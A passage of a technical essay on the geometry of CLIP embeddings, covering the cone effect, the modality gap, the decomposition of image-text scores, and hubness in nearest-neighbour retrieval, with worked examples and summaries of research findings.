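$$\|m\|^2=m\cdot m=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_i\cdot x_j.$$

The mean pairwise cosine is therefore the squared length of the mean vector. (The sum includes each vector's pairing with itself, which hardly matters when $n$ is large.)

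The cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions averages 0 and usually falls between -0.1 and 0.1. For 5,000 images and captions from MSCOCO, Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between pairs of CLIP image vectors and 0.51 between pairs of text vectors. The lowest cosines were 0.05 and 0.01, so all of the more than 12 million pairs of each kind were less than 90 degrees apart.

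The common description of such a cloud as a narrow cone is a little misleading. With a mean cosine of 0.47, the mean vector has length 0.69, and a typical image vector is about 47 degrees from it. Liang and colleagues illustrate the narrowness by calculating that a cloud with a mean cosine of 0.56 covers less than $1/2^{512}$ of the sphere. Their calculation underestimates the full width of the cone by setting it equal to the average angle between two vectors. The true share is still tiny, but in 512 dimensions any cap clearly smaller than a hemisphere also covers a tiny share of the sphere.

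*Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (2026), a paper on fast search, uses a simple model of the cone. Every vector is a shared direction with weight $\rho$ plus an individual remainder at a right angle to it, and the mean cosine is $\rho^2$. If all vectors have the same weight, the shared direction adds the same amount to every cosine and cannot change a ranking. If a query has weight $\rho_q$ and a document has weight $\rho_d$, the cosine is

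$$\rho_q\rho_d+\sqrt{(1-\rho_q^2)(1-\rho_d^2)}\,\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between their remainders. Take a query with weight 0.7. A document with weight 0.7 and a remainder cosine of 0.2 scores 0.59, and a document with weight 0.8 and a remainder cosine of only 0.1 scores 0.60. The less relevant document wins because it leans further toward the shared direction.

A vector's similarity to the mean $m$ measures this lean. For vectors of length 1, the average of $x_i\cdot x_j$ over all $j$ is exactly $x_i\cdot m$, so one inner product with the mean replaces thousands of comparisons. Levi and Gilboa call a vector's average cosine with all others its conformity. For both images and captions, they found a correlation of 0.9998 between conformity and cosine with the mean. We learn little about CLIP from this, because the relation is an algebraic identity for normalized vectors.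 The correlation falls just short of 1 because they took the mean of the raw vectors instead of the normalized ones.

Stretch needs a different measure. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-m)(x_i-m)^\top,$$

and its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The sorted list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. For normalized vectors the eigenvalues sum to $1-\|m\|^2$, or about 0.53 for CLIP's images, so an even spread over 512 directions would give each a variance of about 0.001. The mean pairwise cosine cannot detect an uneven spectrum. The four vectors (±0.99, ±0.14) have their mean at the origin and a mean cosine of 0, yet every pair is nearly parallel or nearly opposite. The variances, 0.98 and 0.02, reveal the stretch.

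All these measures depend on the reference set. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* supposes that medical images form a narrower cone than everyday photographs because they resemble each other more. If so, a high mean cosine for a thousand chest X-rays would come partly from what X-rays have in common and only partly from an offset that the encoder gives every input.

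### The four parts of a score

A score between an image and a text anchor separates in a similar way. Let $x$ be the image vector, $t$ the anchor, and $m_x$ and $m_t$ the means of the images and anchors in the reference set. Writing $x=m_x+(x-m_x)$ and $t=m_t+(t-m_t)$ and multiplying out gives

$$x\cdot t=m_x\cdot m_t+(x-m_x)\cdot m_t+m_x\cdot(t-m_t)+(x-m_x)\cdot(t-m_t).$$

The constant $m_x\cdot m_t$ is the average score over all images and anchors. The input offset $(x-m_x)\cdot m_t$ is this image's average score over all anchors, minus that constant. The anchor offset $m_x\cdot(t-m_t)$ is this anchor's average score over all images, minus the same constant. The specific part $(x-m_x)\cdot(t-m_t)$ is the remainder, and it is the only term that depends on the pairing of this image with this anchor.

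The formula also shows that an anchor can have an offset only if the mean of the images is not at the origin, and an image can have one only if the mean of the anchors is not there.

You can calculate the parts from the averages of a table of scores, without the vectors. Here are nine invented scores for three photographs and three anchors.

| | "dog" | "car" | "snapshot" | Average | Input offset |
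|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.25 | +0.02 |
| Car photo | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 | +0.01 |
| Beach photo | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 | |
| Anchor offset | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.04 | | |

"Snapshot" has the highest score in every row. Subtracting the constant of 0.23 and both offsets from each score leaves the specific parts.

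| | "dog" | "car" | "snapshot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Car photo | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Beach photo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the score of 0.27 between the dog photo and "dog" is 0.23 + 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.04. The specific parts are positive for the two correct pairs, negative for the two swapped pairs, and zero for "snapshot". "Snapshot" may well be true of all three pictures, but its scores do not help tell them apart. A phrase with a large anchor offset can become a hub, meaning a near neighbour of many images.

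The specific part of a pair's score depends on the reference set, so it isn't a fixed property of the pair. If a second dog photo with the same scores as the first replaces the beach photo, the average for "dog" rises from 0.21 to 0.24, and the specific part between the dog photo and "dog" falls from 0.04 to about 0.027, although neither the photo nor the text has changed. The list of anchors matters too, since the beach photo's offset of −0.03 may simply reflect the lack of an anchor that describes a beach.

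### How far off centre CLIP is

Levi and Gilboa measured the image and text embeddings that CLIP's ViT-B/32 model produces on MSCOCO, before length normalization. For each type, they divided the length of the mean vector by the length of the vector of standard deviations, which indicates how far embeddings typically lie from their mean. The ratio was 0.94 for images and 1.03 for text, so each mean is about as far from the origin as the embeddings typically are from that mean.

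A ratio of $r$ implies a mean cosine of roughly $r^2/(1+r^2)$, which gives 0.47 for images and 0.51 for text. These are the values that Liang and colleagues measured directly. Together with the length of the modality gap, they also give an estimate of the constant in the decomposition. Since

$$\|m_x-m_t\|^2=\|m_x\|^2+\|m_t\|^2-2\,m_x\cdot m_t,$$

a gap of 0.82 means that 0.67 is about 0.47 + 0.51 − 2$\,m_x\cdot m_t$, and the constant is about 0.15. A photograph and a caption picked at random from MSCOCO should therefore have a cosine near 0.15 on average. Correct captions average about 0.30 under the same model, so roughly half of a typical correct score is the constant.

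No image vector lay close to the mean of the image vectors. The average distance from it was 7.59, with a standard deviation of only 0.44. Levi and Gilboa describe each cloud as a thin ellipsoidal shell. It is an ellipsoid because some coordinates vary much more than others, and its axes are tilted because the coordinates are strongly correlated.

An ellipsoid is only a summary of the cloud's shape. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIP's vectors as a mixture of many clusters of directions instead of one cloud. The mixture was better at distinguishing MSCOCO photographs from photographs of other subjects, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.895, compared with 0.860 for the single cloud. The decomposition is exact for clouds of any shape, so it doesn't depend on which description fits better.

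### Whether the offset is useful

Levi and Gilboa argue that the off-centre position helps CLIP deal with false negatives. A training batch may contain two photographs of surfers with nearly interchangeable captions, but the loss treats each caption as wrong for the other photograph. The loss is lower when the scores for such common scenes vary less between captions. An off-centre cloud allows this because a vector near the mean direction is moderately similar to everything, whereas no vector can be when the embeddings are spread over a sphere centred at the origin.

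They demonstrated this with a cloud of 1,000 random vectors of 512 entries. When the cloud was centred at the origin, the mean vector was no more similar to the others than an extreme vector was. When they moved the centre to (10, 5, 5, 0, …), the mean became much more similar to the rest. The calculated cosine between a typical vector in the shifted cloud and the mean is about 0.48, compared with 0.23 between two typical vectors. The decomposition gives the same result, since an image close to the mean has a short remainder $x-m_x$ and therefore small specific parts for every phrase.

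In their main experiment, they moved CLIP's image cloud toward and away from the origin and recalculated the loss on all 5,000 MSCOCO pairs at once. The loss was lowest near the trained position. Moving the cloud to the origin reduced the loss for pairs the model already matched correctly but increased it for the others. Moving the text cloud, or both clouds, gave similar results.

This shows that the trained position suits the rest of the trained model, as expected after training, but not that CLIP needs an offset. Levi and Gilboa moved the clouds without retraining the model, and the loss does not fix the overall level of the cosines, so a model with centred clouds and different weights might do just as well.

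They also predicted that common themes would lie nearer the mean. They tested this by using conformity to measure how common a theme is, but conformity is itself similarity to the mean, so the test could not fail. Their sample pictures offer some independent support, since the high-conformity ones show scenes that could be anywhere and the low-conformity ones show distinctive people or objects. However, their text and a figure caption describe the two groups in opposite ways for ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs.

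Yu and colleagues provide better evidence. They sorted MSCOCO captions by how common their concepts were, then applied an earlier method that rescales all directions to equal variance and rates a caption as less typical the further it lies from the mean. The caption with more common concepts was rated more typical about 78 percent of the time. The concept counts do not depend on the embeddings, but they come from MSCOCO rather than CLIP's training data, and rescaled distance is not the same as the angle to the mean.

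### Initialization or training

Another explanation is that the cone exists before training. Liang and colleagues found that pairs of images had an average cosine of 0.99 in an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network. Random noise inputs also produced a cone, so it cannot come only from the data.

The main cause is the nonlinear steps between layers. The common ReLU step sets negative entries to zero, so the vectors it outputs have no negative entries. One wide random layer followed by a ReLU raises the cosine of two perpendicular inputs from 0 to about 0.32. A second such layer raises it to 0.49 and a third to 0.60. Liang and colleagues prove that the cosine rises with high probability at each such layer, unless the two vectors already point in nearly the same direction or differ greatly in length. In their experiments, networks without nonlinear steps showed little of the effect.

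Each random initialization also produced its own cone, even for the same data. CLIP's two encoders therefore start with their clouds apart. To test how much this matters, Liang and colleagues trained one model normally and another after rotating the text cloud onto the image cloud. The gap between the means grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the normal model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the rotated one. Training opened a gap even when the clouds started almost together, but the starting position still had a large influence.

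In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) conclude that initialization cannot be the main cause of the gap. They trained small CLIP models on pictures of digits that varied in five attributes, such as color and thickness. When the captions mentioned every attribute, training closed even a large initial gap. The fewer attributes the captions mentioned, the larger the final gap. They found the same pattern when they trained on real photographs and cut the captions to a half or a quarter.

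They argue that an image encoder cannot predict which details a caption will include, so matching pairs can't come very close together. Training can then reduce the loss further only by moving mismatched pairs apart, and since CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, this separates the image and text clouds.

In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) instead attribute the gap to contrastive training itself, because a gap remained after they removed the other proposed causes. Schrodi and colleagues repeated a version of this experiment with two image encoders that started from identical weights. The final distance between the means was 0.06 when both encoders received the same pictures, and 0.27 when one received a random crop half the time. Contrastive training may therefore account for a small gap, but missing information made it more than four times as large.

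These experiments are more persuasive than shifting the embeddings after training, because they change the supposed cause and retrain the model. Their main weakness is their small scale. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* criticizes most work on the gap for relying on small numbers of pairs. Schrodi and colleagues do report figures for larger models, whose developers had trained them with and without filtering out badly matched pairs. In the largest group, filtering reduced the gap on MSCOCO only from 0.875 to about 0.85 or 0.86. Filtered web captions still leave out most of what a picture shows, so this small change is compatible with their explanation but isn't strong evidence for it.

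The gap and the offset are also different quantities. A gap of 0.82 requires at least one of the two means to lie 0.41 or more from the origin, but two clouds with the same off-centre mean would have no gap. An explanation of the gap therefore explains only part of the offset. Still, in the accounts of both Levi and Gilboa and Schrodi and colleagues, the positions of the embeddings affect how sharp the model's probabilities are. The temperature sharpens or flattens all of these probabilities together, whereas moving a single image's vector changes them only for that image. When Schrodi and colleagues trained a model further on shortened captions, the gap grew more if they kept the temperature fixed, which suggests that the gap and the temperature can substitute for each other.

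### A few dominant directions

Much of the offset comes from a few coordinates. Levi and Gilboa found that coordinates 93 and 134 of the 512 were enough to separate MSCOCO's images from its captions perfectly, and two coordinates were also enough in the larger ViT-L/14 model. The loss can't explain this concentration, because rotating all the vectors would spread the difference over every coordinate without changing the loss. The cause must be something else, perhaps the encoder's architecture or the training algorithm.

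Schrodi and colleagues found that such coordinates vary a lot within one modality and hardly at all within the other, which makes them a source of offsets in the decomposition. If every text has the value 0.3 on some coordinate and the images range from 0 to 0.2, the coordinate adds the same amount, between 0 and 0.06, to all of an image's scores.

When Schrodi and colleagues set these coordinates to zero one after another and renormalized the vectors, performance dropped sharply and then recovered only in part. They give an example with an image vector (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), a matching text (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) and a mismatched text (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). Setting the first coordinate to zero makes the mismatched text score higher than the matching one.

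| | Matching text | Mismatched text |
|---|---|---|
| All four entries | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Without the first entry | 0.822 | 0.917 |
| Without the first two entries | 0.993 | 0.986 |

The matching text scores higher when all four entries are kept. Its entries off the dominant axis are tiny, so it points almost exactly along that axis, as the image does. Removing that axis reverses the ranking, and removing the next entry as well restores it. A dominant coordinate can decide a ranking even when both texts have the same value on it, because it changes how much normalization scales the other entries.

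Unequal variance also affects the specific part, which is a sum over the perpendicular directions of the images' covariance matrix. Each direction adds the product of the image's and the anchor's offsets from their means. If both lie 0.3 above their means along a stretched direction, that direction adds 0.09. A narrow direction where neither offset exceeds 0.05 adds at most 0.0025. It would take at least 36 such narrow directions to equal the stretched one, even if the stretched one only separates photographs from drawings and the narrow ones separate breeds of dog.

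*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) describes a related error. It models a group of CLIP vectors with the Kent distribution, which is roughly an elliptical bell curve on a sphere. For a vector $z$, the logarithm of the density is, up to a constant,

$$\kappa\,\gamma_1\cdot z+\beta\left[(\gamma_2\cdot z)^2-(\gamma_3\cdot z)^2\right],$$

where $\gamma_1$ is the group's mean direction, $\gamma_2$ a direction in which the group spreads widely and $\gamma_3$ one in which it is narrow. The cosine with an anchor at $\gamma_1$ captures only the linear term. Suppose that two images both have a cosine of 0.8 with the anchor, and that one deviates by 0.6 along $\gamma_2$ and the other by 0.6 along $\gamma_3$. With $\beta=2$, the image that deviates in the wide direction is about four times as typical of the group, yet their cosine scores are equal. The argument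 is sound if the groups have this shape and the anchor lies at their centre, but CLIP's modality gap places text anchors well away from the centre of any group of images.

### Language-model encoders and the length of a text

Encoders taken from language models can be far more off-centre than CLIP. BERT and GPT-2 were trained to predict words, which does not directly push the vectors of different sentences apart. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in word embeddings, cites Ethayarajh's 2019 finding that average cosines in the upper layers of these models approach 1. A cosine of 0.9 between two sentences may therefore not indicate that they are similar.

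*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), who traced much of this to a few "rogue dimensions" with oversized values. In the 2026 paper's tests, the measures that beat cosine on crowded encoders used ranks or absolute differences, which limit the influence of any single coordinate. The paper also cites evidence that contrastive training spreads the vectors out. CLIP, with mean cosines of about 0.5, falls between the extremes, which is plausible because its loss never directly pushes images away from each other.

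In an off-centre space, the length of a text can affect its cosines too. Many users of language models compute one vector for a text by averaging the vectors of its tokens, the words or word pieces that the model processes. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token vector as a shared mean $\mu$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Averaging $n$ tokens leaves $\mu$ intact and shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so longer texts lie closer to $\mu$ and to each other. For unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

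$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the ratio of noise to shared direction, not the weight in the cone model. Their simulation used $d = 4{,}096$, $\sigma = 1$ and a $\mu$ of length 10, which makes $\rho$ about 41. With these values, the formula gives two unrelated texts an expected cosine of 0.20 at 10 tokens each, 0.71 at 100 and 0.96 at 1,000.

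The effect is large in real models. Mitra and Kumar examined 164 programming problems with solutions in four languages. Across four models, the ratio of the solutions' lengths alone explained 52 to 75 percent of the variation in cosine with Python. Some researchers had taken high cosines with Python as evidence that language models for code represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. For translated sentences in Mistral-7B, a general language model, length explained 23 percent of the variation in cosine between English and French and 33 percent between English and German.

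CLIP normally takes the text vector from a single position at the end of the text instead of averaging its tokens. Mitra and Kumar scored 400 artificial captions of different lengths against one image of random noise, and length explained 21 percent of the variation in scores. When they averaged the tokens, length explained less than 1 percent.

They attribute the result for averaged tokens to CLIP's weaker anisotropy, which they say makes $\rho$ small, but by their own definition it makes $\rho$ larger. The formula also predicts almost no length effect at either extreme, since the cosine stays near 1 when $\rho$ is tiny and near 0 when it is huge. The formula therefore doesn't explain the CLIP result. It also applies to two texts, whereas the experiment compared a text with an image. The 21 percent suggests that a prompt's length may contribute to its anchor offset, but we can't tell from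 one noise image how large the contribution is for photographs.

### Effects on the three readings

Each way of reading a score cancels different parts of it.

| Reading | Parts that cancel | Parts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing anchors for one input | Constant, input offset | Anchor offset, specific part |
| Comparing inputs for one anchor | Constant, anchor offset | Input offset, specific part |
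| Interpreting the number by itself | None | All four |

An image's scores for two anchors can't be compared directly if the anchors have different offsets. For the dog photo, "snapshot" scores 0.02 higher than "dog" because its offset is 0.06 higher and its specific part is only 0.04 lower. "Dog" and "car" have the same offset, so their scores can be compared directly.

The constant, by contrast, does not hurt accuracy here. Schrodi and colleagues compared average text vectors with average image vectors for the same attributes and objects. Shifting the text vectors to remove the modality gap raised the average cosine between the two from 0.39 to 0.86 on one dataset. The text vectors' accuracy at identifying attributes barely changed, going from 19.74 to 19.70 percent.

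When a user ranks images by one phrase, differences between the images' own offsets distort the ranking. "Dog" scores 0.18 with both the car photo and the beach photo, so they appear equally dog-like. The specific part of the score is −0.04 for the car photo and 0 for the beach photo, but the car photo's input offset is 0.04 higher, which makes the totals equal. Conformity can't substitute for this offset because it measures how similar an image is to other images, whereas the input offset depends on how similar the image is to the average text.

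A single cosine score includes both the contribution of the offsets and the part specific to the photo and prompt. The car photo scores 0.28 with "snapshot" and 0.26 with "car", but the specific part is 0 for "snapshot" and 0.04 for "car". Any threshold that accepts the photo as a match for "car" therefore also accepts it for "snapshot". Subtracting the offsets would solve this problem but not the one caused by stretching, since a few high-variance directions can dominate the specific part.

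## Phrases that lie close to everything

An anchor with a large offset scores high with every image, so it can be among the closest phrases for unrelated images. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied this problem, called hubness, in *Hubs in Space* by counting how often each point appears among the nearest neighbours of the others.

### Counting appearances

Suppose a program lists the $k$ closest phrases for every image in a collection. The k-occurrence of a phrase $t$, written $N_k(t)$, is the number of images whose list contains it. A hub has a very high k-occurrence, and an anti-hub has a k-occurrence of zero. The lists for $n$ images have $nk$ places in total, so the average k-occurrence is fixed, and a phrase that takes more than its share of places leaves fewer for the rest.

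In the table of nine invented scores, "snapshot" ranks first for all three photographs, so its 1-occurrence is 3. "Dog" and "car" each have a 1-occurrence of 0, even though one photograph shows a dog and another shows a car.

Radovanović and colleagues measured hubness by the skewness of these counts. For $p$ phrases with k-occurrences $N_1,\dots,N_p$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

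$$\text{skewness}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(\frac{N_j-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3.$$

Symmetric counts have a skewness of 0, and a few very large counts make it strongly positive. When each list holds one phrase, the highest possible skewness is $(p-2)/\sqrt{p-1}$, which occurs when the same phrase fills every list. This maximum is 0.71 for the three invented anchors and about 32 for a vocabulary of 1,000, so comparing skewness between vocabularies of very different sizes can mislead.

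### Why central points become hubs

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain the cause with points drawn from a bell-shaped cloud around the origin. The squared distance between two of them is

$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,x\cdot y.$$

In many dimensions, two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their dot product is small and the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared lengths. A point slightly closer to the centre than the others is therefore slightly closer to almost everything.

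This small advantage matters only because no point has close neighbours. In two dimensions, a point near the edge of the cloud has others right beside it, and they are closer to it than a central point is. In hundreds of dimensions, all candidates are almost equally far away, so a small advantage that applies to every list puts a point in many of them. With 20,000 points, lists of five nearest neighbours and a very large number of dimensions, a rough calculation suggests that a point whose squared length is two standard deviations below average should appear in about 44 lists. A point of average length should appear in about 0.2, so most such points appear in none.

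Deleting the hubs doesn't solve the problem, because the next most central points take their place. A user who removes "photo" from a vocabulary may then find "picture" close to everything instead. Collecting more points doesn't help either, since hubs result from the shape of the distribution.

High dimensionality alone does not produce hubs, although Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009) called hubness an inherent property of high-dimensional space. Salvy and colleagues spread 20,000 points evenly over a sphere in 32 dimensions and found no hubs, because no point on such a sphere is more central than another. They attribute hubness to uneven density. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where the cloud is denser, so points in dense regions appear in more nearest-neighbour lists.

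CLIP's normalized vectors also lie on a sphere, but they cluster around a mean direction, so the central vectors are those at a small angle to it. Salvy and colleagues tested normalization on other encoders and found that it reduced the average share of anti-hubs from 20 to 12 percent.

### Concepts that never appear in the lists

Anti-hubs are easy to overlook because they never appear in the output. "Wheelchair" may score higher on photographs that show a wheelchair than on any others, yet never be among the five closest phrases for any image, because more central phrases score higher still. A researcher who reads only those five phrases for each image may see "outdoor scene" hundreds of times and "wheelchair" never, and wrongly conclude that the collection contains no wheelchairs.

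A k-occurrence of zero can also be correct, if no image shows the concept, or arise by chance when the lists have few places relative to the number of phrases. If each of 10,000 images is assigned one of 10,000 phrases at random, about 37 percent of the phrases are never assigned. Scoring the phrase on images known to show the concept tests whether a zero is informative. If the phrase is missing from their lists too, its absence elsewhere is not evidence about what the collection contains.

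Salvy and colleagues measured hubness in DINOv2 and DINOv3, two recent encoders that Meta trained on images alone. For each image, they listed the five nearest other images. The table shows the share of anti-hubs, followed by how often the most frequent 1 percent of images appeared in these lists, as a multiple of the average.

| Images | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10%, 4.4 times | 20%, 8.0 times |
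| CIFAR-10 | 14%, 6.5 times | 24%, 9.0 times |
| Faces (FFHQ) | 12%, 5.8 times | 26%, 10.1 times |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | 13%, 5.8 times | 23%, 9.0 times |

Without hubness, the expected share of anti-hubs would be less than 1 percent and the expected ratio slightly above 2. DINOv3's vectors have 4,096 entries and DINOv2's have 1,024, but this doesn't show that longer vectors caused the difference in hubness. Hubness depends on the number of directions in which the data actually vary, and the two encoders were also trained differently.

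The figures for CLIP-based retrieval are higher. In *NeighborRetr*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model initialized from CLIP's ViT-B/32 on MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos, and used captions to retrieve videos. With ordinary training, the skewness of the counts was 5.97, and 63 percent of the videos were anti-hubs, a term they also apply to items that appear in very few lists. Among six other retrieval models, the share of anti-hubs ranged from 34 to 78 percent.

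Lin and colleagues also examined CLIP without fine-tuning, listing the 15 closest photographs for each caption in a test set. A few photographs, known as hubs, appeared in a great many lists, and many appeared in almost none. Most of the relevant photographs appeared in fairly few lists, so the strongest hubs were mostly wrong answers. This last finding is less certain than the counts because they used CLIP's own text encoder to decide which additional photographs were relevant to a caption.

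Both experiments used captions to search for images or videos. Inspection with text anchors does the reverse and ranks phrases for each image. An image becomes a hub because of its input offset, and a phrase because of its anchor offset, so the share of anti-hubs may differ between the two directions.

### The mean is the best possible hub

Which direction has the highest average cosine with a set of images? Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the normalized image vectors, $m$ their mean, and $t$ any vector of length 1. Then

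$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\cdot t=m\cdot t=\|m\|\cos(m,t).$$

The average is highest when $t$ points in the same direction as $m$, where it equals the length of the mean, $\|m\|$. Deguchi and colleagues give the same result.

On MSCOCO, the mean $m$ of CLIP's image vectors has length $\|m\|$ of about 0.69. A text vector pointing in the direction of $m$ would therefore have an average cosine of 0.69 with all the photographs, whereas correct captions average about 0.30 with the photographs they describe. The modality gap keeps ordinary texts away from that direction. A randomly chosen caption has an average cosine of about 0.15 with the photographs, so a typical caption lies roughly 77 degrees from $m$. But the gap also lowers the scores of correct captions, so a text could outscore them by moving only part of the way toward $m$.

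*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports the same imbalance in ImageBind, a model that puts images, text and sound in one space. The test used captions to search for images, so the relevant centre was the mean of the captions. That centre had an average cosine of 0.454 with the captions, while images had an average of 0.311 with their own correct captions. These figures fit the formula, since 0.454 squared is 0.206, close to the reported average cosine of 0.219 between two texts.

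The strongest natural hub in that test was much weaker than this limit allows. It was the top result for 102 of 25,000 captions, which is about 20 times the average for the 5,000 images but only 0.4 percent of all searches. An image that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately altered was a far stronger hub, with an average cosine of 0.392 and the top rank for 21,136 captions.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that searches between images and text are especially vulnerable because true pairs score low. Two random images in ImageBind have an average cosine of 0.292, nearly as high as that of a photograph and its correct caption. An intruder that scores higher than a true caption may still score lower than a similar photograph. This fits their results for searches with images, where altered images rarely came first in two of the four models.

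A phrase can have a high average score without ranking first for any image. Suppose "photo" scores 0.25 with every image, each image has one accurate phrase that scores 0.30, and all other phrases score below 0.25. "Photo" then ranks second for every image. How high a phrase ranks depends on how large its offset is compared with the image-specific parts of its competitors' scores.

### Why vague phrases average highest

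Some of this advantage would remain in a perfect model. CLIP's ideal score is the logarithm of how much more often an image and a text occur together than chance would predict, plus a constant $C$. Since $p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))=p(x\mid y)/p(x)$, the average score of a phrase $y$ over all images is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tau}
=C+\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}
=C-D\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid y)\big).$$

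Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of images in general differs from the distribution of images that accompany the phrase. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The phrase with the highest average therefore gives the least information about which image it belongs to.

In an invented example, one photograph in ten shows a dog and one in a thousand shows a borzoi. The caption "a photo" is equally likely to accompany any photograph. The captions "a dog" and "a borzoi" are each correct 90 percent of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the photographs that don't show the named animal. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the ideal cosines, measured from the common constant, are as follows.

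| Phrase | Borzoi | Other dog | No dog | Average over all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "a dog" | +0.022 | +0.022 | −0.022 | −0.018 |
| "a borzoi" | +0.068 | −0.023 | −0.023 | −0.023 |

"A photo" has the highest average score, but it ranks last for the borzoi and second for the other dogs. It ranks first only for photographs without a dog, which no other phrase on the list fits. An ideal model ranks a phrase above a completely vague one whenever the phrase is more common with a given image than in the data as a whole, so a specific phrase that matches the image well should rank higher.

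The anchor offset thus partly reflects how specific a phrase is. Subtracting each phrase's average would give "a borzoi" and "a photo" nearly the same score on pictures without a dog, although only "a photo" is true of them.

The offset also depends on the images in the average. If these come from another distribution $q(x)$, the average score becomes

$$C+D\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)-D\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid y)\big).$$

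Only the last term depends on the phrase, so the phrase whose usual images most resemble the collection ranks first. In an album of dog photographs, that phrase may well be "a dog", which acts as a hub because it describes nearly every photograph.

When an accurate, specific phrase scores lower than a vague one, there are two likely explanations. People may seldom mention the detail when they caption such pictures, in which case even the ideal score would be low, or the model may have failed to learn the association. *SPECS* (2025), a paper on grading long captions, tested how often correct detail raises the cosine. It cut detailed captions into pieces and added one correct piece at a time. CLIP's cosine rose in only 62.6 percent of cases, and SigLIP's in 58.6 percent. When the added piece came from another image's caption, CLIP's cosine fell in 68.3 percent of cases.

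An ideal score would rise whenever the new detail is more likely given the image than given the earlier part of the caption alone. Correct details should usually meet that condition, so 62.6 percent is low. Some failures may come from the automatic cutting, which sometimes split captions into pieces with little information.

### A meaningless string that outscores human captions

Deguchi and colleagues searched for the strongest text hub in each of ten CLIP-type models. For ViT-B/32, they found a string of unrelated words and word fragments with an average CLIPScore of 0.842 on MSCOCO's test photographs, compared with 0.759 for human captions. The string scored higher than the human caption on 78.6 percent of the photographs.

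The string's average cosine is therefore 0.337. The formula for the best hub then puts the string about 61 degrees from the mean of the images, compared with 77 degrees for a typical caption. A plot of the vectors also shows the string outside the cluster of captions, toward the centre of the images.

This result probably occurs because CLIP's loss compares only texts in its training data, so it does nothing directly to lower the scores of strings that nobody writes. Vagueness can't explain the result, because in an ideal model a completely vague text scores exactly the constant, and a caption written for a particular photograph should normally score higher.

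The hub strings scored higher on average than human captions in all ten models on MSCOCO, but in only five on nocaps, a collection that includes many objects missing from MSCOCO's captions. Deguchi and colleagues had selected the strings using other MSCOCO photographs, and a different collection has a different mean, so some loss was to be expected. The loss was largest in one of Apple's models, where the string averaged 1.023 on MSCOCO, against 0.837 for human captions, but only 0.814 on nocaps, against 0.841.

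The strings also disrupted searches for captions. The table shows how often the first result on MSCOCO was a correct caption before and after Deguchi and colleagues added one copy of the model's hub string to the collection.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 50.5% | 44.2% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, larger images | 57.0% | 52.4% |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 64.7% | 59.7% |
| AltCLIP | 57.9% | 50.4% |
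| Apple ViT-H/14, larger images | 70.4% | 41.1% |

Adding a randomly chosen caption to the collection for ViT-B/32 left the figure at 50.5 percent. Apple's model was the most accurate before the addition and the least accurate after it, so a model can retrieve well and still have exploitable hubs.

For ViT-B/32, the drop of 6.3 points is small compared with the string's 78.6 percent win rate because the string needs a higher score to cause a search error than to win a comparison. It wins a comparison by scoring higher than one human caption, but it causes a search error only if it outscores the best of thousands of captions for a photograph whose first result was previously correct.

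A researcher who types ordinary words into a vocabulary will not include such a string by accident. A vocabulary collected automatically from the web might include one, since it can contain fragments and garbled text. For caption grading, the result means that a caption can get a high CLIPScore without being a sentence.

Every string that Deguchi and colleagues print contains "photo" or "photographer", and they suggest that the frequency of such words in training data may be responsible. Frequency alone would give a phrase no advantage under the ideal score, which divides by $p(y)$, the phrase's overall probability. But words such as "photo" are frequent partly because they fit pictures of every kind, and that does raise their average score.

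### When a hub is the right answer

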